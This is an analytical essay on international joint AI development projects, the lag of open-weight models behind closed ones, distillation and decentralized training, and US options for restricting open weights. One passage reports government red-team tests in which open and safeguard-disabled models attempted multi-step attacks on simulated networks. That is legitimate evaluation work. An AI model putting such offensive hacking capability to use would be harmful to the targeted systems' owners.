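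Chinese readings of American policy also vary. Zhou Li writes that Washington is tightening national control over AI and cites the proposal for 5% government stakes in the leading companies. But he sees the blacklisting of Anthropic as a sign of deep contradictions within the US government. Someone who thinks the government is divided is less likely to suspect a secret national project.

Talks could correct some of the misunderstandings. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's official record of the meeting gives little detail. The Cairo Review proposes that the two countries notify each other before releasing models with dangerous cyber or biological abilities, and that they report incidents. Each government would then learn more about what the other's companies release, but it still couldn't rule out a secret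 training project.

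## Could several countries build it together?

A joint project could give Washington and Beijing an alternative to competing state projects, and give other countries a say in a technology that American and Chinese companies dominate. People often call any such plan a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but the plans differ on whether companies could keep building frontier models and on who would make the decisions.

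### Three kinds of joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive plan, in which one consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would make cloud companies block any other training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and would deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. Staff would work in an isolated, heavily guarded facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would stop if they failed. The paper gives no budget or voting rule and sets political feasibility aside.

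The limit on training would be hard to maintain. GPT-4 had already used about 20 times as much compute as the limit allowed. Hausenloy and colleagues expected algorithms to improve and wanted to lower the limit over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the limit would have to fall by a factor of 216 over three years. That would put it at about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, little more than twice what GPT-2 used in 2019. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found a fall of about threefold a year, which would put the limit at about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or 20 times GPT-2's total. Many universities and small companies can afford either amount. The necessary cut might be smaller, since small training runs don't get the full benefit of better algorithms.

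A "CERN for AI" in the narrower sense is a public laboratory that works alongside private companies and has no power to stop them. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a blueprint for one in Europe, whose mission would be to build trustworthy AI. An earlier report by the same think tank, then called the International Center for Future Generations, proposed spending €30–35 billion over three years on computing alone. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, instead uses the label for a joint effort to develop advanced AI itself, which is closer to MAGIC.

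The third kind is Belfield's allied public-private partnership, in which the United States, its democratic allies and the big Western technology companies would jointly pay for the largest training runs.

| | MAGIC | "CERN for AI" | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs the treaty | Mainly European states | The US, democratic allies and companies |
| Funding | Member states | Mostly public money | Governments, companies and large investors |
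| Decisions | No voting rule | A governing body that balances speed and oversight | The US decides after consulting the others |
| Weights | Kept in the secure facility | Kept by the laboratory, or passed to licensed bodies | Kept by the project, or passed to licensed bodies in member countries |
| Outsiders | May not train frontier models | Carry on as before | May train, but the partnership could get the best chips first |

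### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a joint project among allied countries, combined with a ban on rival projects. It includes a draft treaty, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, in order to make it easier for China to join, even though a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips.

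The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its approval to train any other model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. That limit already looks too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than a tenth as many operations. The draft allows the project to change the limit.

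Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that did not respect the limit.

Voting power would depend on share ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold a combined 15%. Countries that follow the rules would receive another 10% for free, half of it split equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

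Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The two-thirds vote would restrain the United States less than it seems to. Companies and individuals could buy shares but not vote. Until other countries bought some of the 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes, and the American portion would be

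52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%

This is just over two thirds, so at the start the only real check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree. The draft treaty leaves that requirement out, and anyone negotiating for a smaller country should insist on putting it back.

The design also has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut down the project's data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and split the key among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. The key s becomes the starting value of a random curve,

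f(x) = s + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x<sup>2</sup> + … + a<sub>5</sub>x<sup>5</sup>

and each founder receives one point on it. Any six points determine the whole curve, and so f(0) = s, while five points reveal nothing about s. The method protects stored weights well. But a model has to be decrypted before it can run, so whoever controls a working data centre might still copy it.

Forethought compares the project with three alternatives:

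| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Less risk that one country uses AI to become a dictatorship; more legitimacy; probably more sharing of benefits; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy; more people who could leak secrets |
| Private companies with regulation | Less racing, and more time to deal with risks; better security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
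| UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no Security Council deadlock | Less legitimacy; China less likely to join, which could lead to racing or conflict |

The case against private companies depends heavily on the joint project having a monopoly, or at least a long enough lead to pause when something looks dangerous. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are at most about a year behind the frontier. If China stayed out, the project might have a few months in which it could pause, or it might have to race anyway.

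The author has also become less sure of the idea. In a footnote to a newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author writes that a sudden jump in capabilities from better software now seems less likely to be dramatic. The author also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what their developers intend. Both changes strengthen the case for regulated companies.

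### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's plan would grow in steps and needs no treaty banning other projects. The governments would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current one. They would then train one frontier model and, if that went well, pay for a larger cluster every year or two. In the fourth phase, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers would sell it their best chips first, and companies could buy them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. The partnership would wait until after this phase to seek agreements with adversaries such as China, which would not be invited to join.

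In the project Belfield describes, allies would have less say than under Forethought's design. He considers consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contributions, but thinks they all risk gridlock or the US being outvoted. He expects the US government to decide, with allies free to object or leave.

He ranks the partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. Private companies come first only on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement. He lists feasibility as one quality among seven, but it should count for far more, because nobody benefits from the other six if the partnership never starts.

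Two of his main arguments have weakened since 2024. He expected rising training costs to give governments a reason to share the bill, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that private investors can still easily afford many frontier runs. He also expected control of the chip supply to give the allies a clear lead over China, but that lead now looks fairly small.

His argument about security has held up better. Companies can't easily protect their models from foreign intelligence agencies, while governments have long experience of guarding secrets. Under government security, though, researchers might have to work in windowless rooms, give up their phones and get permission to travel, and many might leave.

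### Satellites, colliders and fighter jets

Intelsat, Forethought's preferred precedent, built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), President Kennedy committed the United States to a global system in May 1961. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set it up with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

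The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them permanently.

The allies accepted American control because the agreements were temporary. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the vote at 40%, and COMSAT later lost its role as manager. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables then weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

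Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a technology it could build alone. But it did so in the 1960s because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and because a global network needed ground stations on foreign soil. AI companies don't need anything like those stations to reach foreign customers, and ChatGPT gained more than a billion users without a treaty.

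The American government also had much more control over satellites than it has over AI. It owned the only Western rockets that could launch them, and it created COMSAT before there was a business to protect. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money, while Anthropic raised about 40 times that in November. Private companies now own most of the chips, and their shareholders would have to give up a profitable business for a joint project. Allies are stronger now in one respect, because the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies to make its best chips.

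CERN is a weaker model for building AI. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Its first accelerator started running in 1957. Its largest, the Large Hadron Collider, started in 2008, fourteen years after members approved it. Each member country has one vote on its governing council and pays according to its national income. Belfield likes that members commit to one machine at a time.

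But no company was trying to build a collider, so CERN never had to compete with trillion-dollar firms for customers or staff. Chatham House notes that CERN has concentrated on fundamental science. It publishes its results and does no military work, and both would be very hard for a laboratory whose models could find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems. CERN also needs outside help with AI. In October 2026 it agreed to develop models with the French company Mistral, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*.

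Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter jet is a better comparison. The American government leads the programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies get work and access according to what they pay. Lockheed won the contract in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Belfield's figure of $400 billion for initial research and development is closer to the cost of developing and buying the whole American fleet.

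The F-35 also shows how little protection a junior partner has. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, which had helped pay for the aircraft, from the programme because Turkey bought a Russian air defence system. An ally that used a hosted AI model could lose access even faster. Airbus, which France and Germany started in 1970 and other European countries joined, is the closest thing to a success without the Americans. It didn't deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. Airbus had time to catch up because airlines keep aircraft for decades, but a frontier model can lose half its market share in twelve weeks.

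### The joint and public projects of 2026

The most important new project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years.

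If the €1 billion also has to last five years, EFAI will have about €200 million a year. That is roughly 1% of what Anthropic was spending on compute alone in the second quarter of 2026. The full €1 billion is about 3% of what the "CERN for AI" campaigners wanted for computing.

The available compute may be less of an obstacle. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives a figure of 100 million GPU hours a year, though software wrote the article and nobody checked it before publication. A GPU is the type of chip that trains most AI models. If the figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running all year, close to the 10,000 that Belfield assigns to the GPT-4 generation. If each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, typical of Nvidia's H100, the yearly total is

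10<sup>8</sup> hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

One training run could therefore be as large as those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but it would use nearly the whole year's supply. Little would be left for serving users or for the experiments from which a laboratory learns how to train a good model. EFAI plans to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. This is probably a better use of its money than copying the leaders.

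Europe's other plans are larger but mostly not about building one model together. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres, at a planned cost of €30 billion. Only about €1 billion was committed, and the chips would be American (Alina Maria Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The Commission wants them running by mid-2028 (Andrei Stan, 2026, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*). Nineteen EU countries also plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl, 2026, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*). On 3 December Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other companies had promised joint projects.

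Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI, and that Europe needs a single research centre. EFAI is a step in that direction, but given its budget, most of the criticism still applies.

Countries outside the EU have mostly built their own projects. In 2024 India approved a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion over five years. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model. A common rule of thumb puts the training of its larger version at about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of GPT-4's total. Apertus is far from the frontier, but MAGIC's original limit would have made it illegal.

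### What each country would have to give up

The United States would give up the most under Forethought's design. It could not deploy or release a model without the agreement of five other founders, and any founder could shut down the project. Its leading companies would have to stop independent training above the limit. Under Belfield's plan, the United States would keep the final decision and mainly have to share access and some secrets.

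Even this may be too much for the current administration, whose June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for citizens of close allies. Forethought expects American leaders to become more willing to share control if they believe AI is about to improve explosively. But the June order, though only one case, suggests that fear could just as easily make them want to keep the technology for themselves.

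China would have to stop its companies from training frontier models without permission, and let outsiders verify this. Under Forethought's design, it would get restricted access to a service in which its main rival held most of the votes. This seems a very poor offer, since Chinese officials already fear that Washington could use Mythos against them. China would have a more equal role in MAGIC, which it could found together with the United States, but both countries would have to trust one facility with their most sensitive technology.

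Middle-sized powers have less to lose, and some are already paying for joint work. They would still have to contribute money, limit companies such as Mistral and give up some of their leverage. Before signing an agreement, the Dutch and Japanese governments could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, but this threat would weaken once the data centres were full. Under Belfield's plan, countries could leave if they disliked American decisions, but they would lose access to the models. A coalition would get better terms if it agreed on its demands before talking to Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

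The US-China talks of 2026 dealt with the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November, which are much more modest than building AI together. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreements like these limit what each country does with its own systems but don't require either to share weights, chips or researchers. Neither government has publicly proposed a joint project.

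A global project with a monopoly therefore looks very unlikely before 2035, with perhaps a 1% chance. An American-led project that gave allies real votes is more plausible. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop put the chance of a US government-led project at 34%. If about one in seven such projects gave allies real votes, the chance of this kind of project would be around 5%. The 1% and 5% figures are rough guesses, and a serious AI accident could change them quickly.

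Joint laboratories that work alongside companies already exist, and more will probably follow. EFAI is unlikely to lead in advanced AI on its present budget, but it could train people and test ideas that companies neglect. It would also give European governments a working team if they ever needed to negotiate a place in a larger joint project.

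## Could open-weight developers or decentralized training reach the frontier?

A country or company that can't afford a frontier project or join a shared one could still get advanced AI if someone publishes the weights. People who hope for this often combine two claims. The first is that companies will keep publishing models close to the frontier, as several did throughout 2026. The second is that people with no large company behind them will train frontier models by pooling their computers over the internet. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker, since the largest such run so far used about 2% of the compute that went into GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

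### How far behind are the open models?

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had released a month earlier (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Kimi scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

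How far open-weight models lag the frontier depends on when you measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap has grown by a day every day since, because no better open model has appeared. The lag at launch shows no steady trend. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Most other estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results from a combined index of many benchmarks and from narrower tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the research organisation METR to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can finish. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and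 Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

| Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
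| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, via Digital Watch, 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The gap on private benchmarks is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model for a public test and the test's questions can end up in the training data. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. His company sells closed models, but AISI's results are consistent with his claim. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a long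 attack against a simulated network. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

The evidence on whether open models are catching up with closed ones is mixed. According to Mozilla, the length of task that a model can finish doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which doesn't suggest that the gap is closing. All these comparisons also leave out the stronger models that companies keep in-house, so the real gap is larger.

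Even a model well behind the frontier can be dangerous. CAISI (2026) describes a joint test with AISI in which Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger hosted one.

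### Why companies publish weights, and why some stop

Customers who have a model's weights can run it privately, adapt it, and rely on it staying the same, since the developer can't change or withdraw their copy. That reliability became a more persuasive reason to want the weights in June 2026, when the US government cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's newest models with one letter. By releasing its weights, a little-known company can win customers who would otherwise choose an American service.

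Publishing a model's weights doesn't stop the developer from charging for its own hosted version. Moonshot started selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, so for twelve days no other company could host it. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists its prices at half those of Claude Opus 5.5, and Moonshot also sells a faster version at twice the normal price. Amazon has a different reason to publish. It rents out computing power, so a free model can bring in money whenever a customer runs it on Amazon's servers.

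Many companies publish the weights of a smaller model and keep their best one closed. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5 as a hosted service. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used about 13 times as much training compute. Alibaba has published several models in its Qwen family but offered the largest version, Qwen3-Max, only through its API. Meta, known for its open Llama models, also withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. Companies can reverse these policies, too. By October, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) listed Muse together with Llama as an open-weight family.

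Open-weight developers may stop publishing their models because rivals can host a copy without having paid for the training, which matters more as training becomes more expensive. Governments could also restrict publishing. Chinese officials spent the summer discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models.

Safety is a third reason to keep a model private, though a developer can instead try to remove dangerous skills before an open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model openly. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only a small part of the progress since then.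 By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, so anyone who wanted the missing skill could download it from a competitor.

Publishing only the weights also limits outsiders, who can modify the model but can't repeat its training. Lambert reserves "open source" for models that come with their training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all stopped publishing, users would keep the old models but fall further behind the frontier each day.

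### How much does distillation explain?

Some open models have come close to closed ones with surprisingly little compute. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, they would explain only about a 2.3-fold reduction over those months. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and distillation or unusual efficiency at Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could also explain the gap.

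A developer that distils a stronger model collects its answers to a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model on them. The weaker model learns much more per page from good answers than from ordinary web text, because they show a problem being solved the way a user wants. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts. The stronger model's provider can make this harder by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning and closing suspicious accounts, but it can't hide the answers without losing its customers.

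In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Klaassen (*The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, 2026) notes that about a week earlier the Justice Department had defended OpenAI's training on copyrighted articles as fair use. She thinks the government can't call one practice fair and the other a "malicious attack". The two positions are easier to reconcile than she suggests, because a company that buys access to Claude agrees to Anthropic's terms, while most newspapers never made a contract with OpenAI. Still, "attack" overstates a breach of contract.

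The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. According to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

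Kimi K3's uneven abilities offer some support for the American view. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. But in CAISI and AISI's test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never took full control of its target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason, since a model that learns from another's answers might copy the other's most visible skills better than its deeper ones.

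K3.1 Pro makes it less convincing that Moonshot's progress comes mainly from copying American models. It is the same base model with far more post-training, according to the announcement on Kimi, Moonshot's website. Within about three months, the score on Moonshot's own measure of hacking skill rose from 33.3% to 90.5% before the cuts. Most of that gain is unlikely to have come from American models, because their public versions have safeguards against hacking requests. As Willison noted, K3.1 Pro also scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index than every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5, which would be hard for a model trained only by copying them.

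Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and money, but the rest of their progress looks like their own work. If so, blocking distillation would lengthen the lag somewhat without making open models uncompetitive. American companies are trying to block it, so the next year should provide some evidence. If Washington is right, the lag should grow well beyond four months.

### How to train one model over the internet

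Companies such as Moonshot still train their models in large data centres. Decentralized training could in principle remove the need for one, but the internet is much slower than the cables inside a data centre.

In ordinary training the chips synchronise at every step. Each chip works out how every weight should change to reduce the errors on its share of the examples. The chips then average their changes, and all of them apply the average before the next step begins. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A byte is eight bits, so sending a full set of changes over a one-gigabit link takes

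200 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek V3 needed about 235,000 training steps. At 27 minutes a step, sending data between machines would alone take twelve years.

The solution is to send much less, much less often. The largest run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, released in March. It worked in rounds:

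1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for 30 steps without contacting the others.
3. The site calculates how far each weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. It divides these changes into blocks of 4,096, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds them to two bits. It saves whatever it left out and adds it to the next round, so that many small changes can still add up.
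5. The sites upload their compressed changes, download everyone else's, and apply the average. They now have identical copies again.

If θ is the model at the start of the round, θ<sub>r</sub> is site r's version after its 30 steps and R is the number of sites, the new model is

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ compress(θ − θ<sub>r</sub>)

where α sets how much of the average change to apply. For most of the run α was 1, and Lidin and colleagues reduced it to 0.65 near the end, when progress slowed.

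Compression cuts the size of each upload by a factor of 146. A block of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each is 131,072 bits. After compression, the site sends 64 numbers, each with two bits for its value and twelve for its position in the block, for a total of 896 bits. For the model with 100 billion weights, one upload shrinks to about 2.7 gigabytes and takes 22 seconds, once every 30 steps. With 20 sites, each would need another seven minutes to download the other 19 updates. In the actual run, each round took about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026).

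Strangers could join the training of Covenant-72B, and they might send junk or copy someone else's work to earn the reward for taking part. A validator tested whether each update reduced the model's errors on a small sample of text. It also checked that the update helped more on the data assigned to the site that sent it than on other data, a test that a site would fail if it had skipped its own work. The system scaled down unusually large updates so that no single site could dominate the average.

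*Agora* (2026) describes a different approach, which divides the model itself between computers so that no single machine has to hold all of it. In its test run, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. The computers have to exchange intermediate results constantly, but computing grows faster than communication as models get bigger, which helps at large scale.

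Training by a community doesn't guarantee that the public gets the weights. Covenant-72B's weights are free to download, but *Agora* aims to keep a model's value within the network of people who trained it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) designs a system in which no participant has a complete copy of the model. Such a model would have no single owner, but users would still depend on a network to run it.

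### Could a volunteer network find enough compute?

The technique works, but the runs are small. A common rule of thumb estimates the total number of operations in a run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training text. The last column compares this estimate with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10<sup>26</sup> |
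|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (*Agora*) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.03% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.06% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.5% |

Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) called Covenant-72B a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. About 20 participants trained it at any given time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, a set that costs several hundred thousand dollars, which is more than most hobbyists could afford.

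Epoch AI calculates that the compute used in decentralized training runs has risen about twentyfold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier models. In December 2025 it put the gap at a factor of about 1,000 and estimated that closing it would take five and a half years if both trends continued. Covenant-72B used about 200 times less compute than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a gap that would close in just under four years at the same rates. But Anthropic's results at that scale also depend on its secret algorithms, so a volunteer network would need more compute than that to match them.

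Rapid growth is also easier from a tiny base. The largest active decentralized training network that Epoch AI found could do about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> useful operations a second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take three and a half years. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, simulated proteins on people's home computers. At its peak speed, the same run would take about 16 months, and by then the model would be out of date. Epoch AI's most hopeful comparison is Bitcoin, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion, an amount that would pay for a frontier run.

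Bitcoin's miners expect to make money, though, and it isn't clear why owners of AI chips would earn more in a volunteer network than by renting the chips out. Demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply, so few good chips are idle. Decentralized training also wastes some of its compute. Going from one site to eight lowers the model's quality about as much as cutting the compute by a third, and Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre. A company that could afford a frontier run would build the data centre instead.

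Volunteers have a better chance with post-training. In much of this work, a model attempts problems many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Many computers can produce attempts independently, using a slightly outdated copy of the model until the next one arrives. The startup Prime Intellect did this with more than 800 computers for INTELLECT-2. Post-training can add a lot to a model, as K3.1 Pro shows. But INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had published, so this approach needs a company to pay for the base model and give it away.

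In April the network behind Covenant-72B was planning to train a model with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Success at that scale would be a good reason to take volunteer networks more seriously. As a rough guess, the chance that one of them matches the best closed model before 2030 is about 2%. Open models from companies will more likely than not still be within a year of the frontier then.

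### Could the United States stop open weights?

American officials have so far left open models mostly alone, and the voluntary reviews of 2026 exempt them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban during the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Pressure for a ban will probably return. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

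Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights when they publish them. American export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. The government could require a licence before an American company publishes a model, and it could restrict what a foreign developer needs for its next one, such as advanced chips, American cloud services and access to hosted models it could distil. These controls are hard to enforce. The White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months later.

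A ban on publishing model weights would affect only developers that American law can reach. It would stop Amazon from releasing the successor to Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind, would remain available to anyone. Americans who wanted an open model would then use a Chinese one, the opposite of what most supporters of a ban want.

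The government could instead ban the use of Chinese models. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to stop sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. A similar order could make Hugging Face remove Chinese weights and stop American companies from hosting them. Large businesses would comply, but criminals and users in other countries could get the same files from a site outside the United States. A ban might still be worthwhile if the main worry were hidden flaws in software that banks and hospitals use, but it would do little against deliberate misuse.

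The Chinese government could do far more to slow open models, because most of the best ones come from companies it controls. If Beijing kept its most advanced models at home, as officials discussed in July, the strongest open model would be American. An American ban would then have a much larger effect.

Any American ban would also face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, an academic who needed a government licence to publish his encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that software like his could be speech. The appeals court relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and did not extend its reasoning to object code, which only machines read. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so it doesn't bind other courts.

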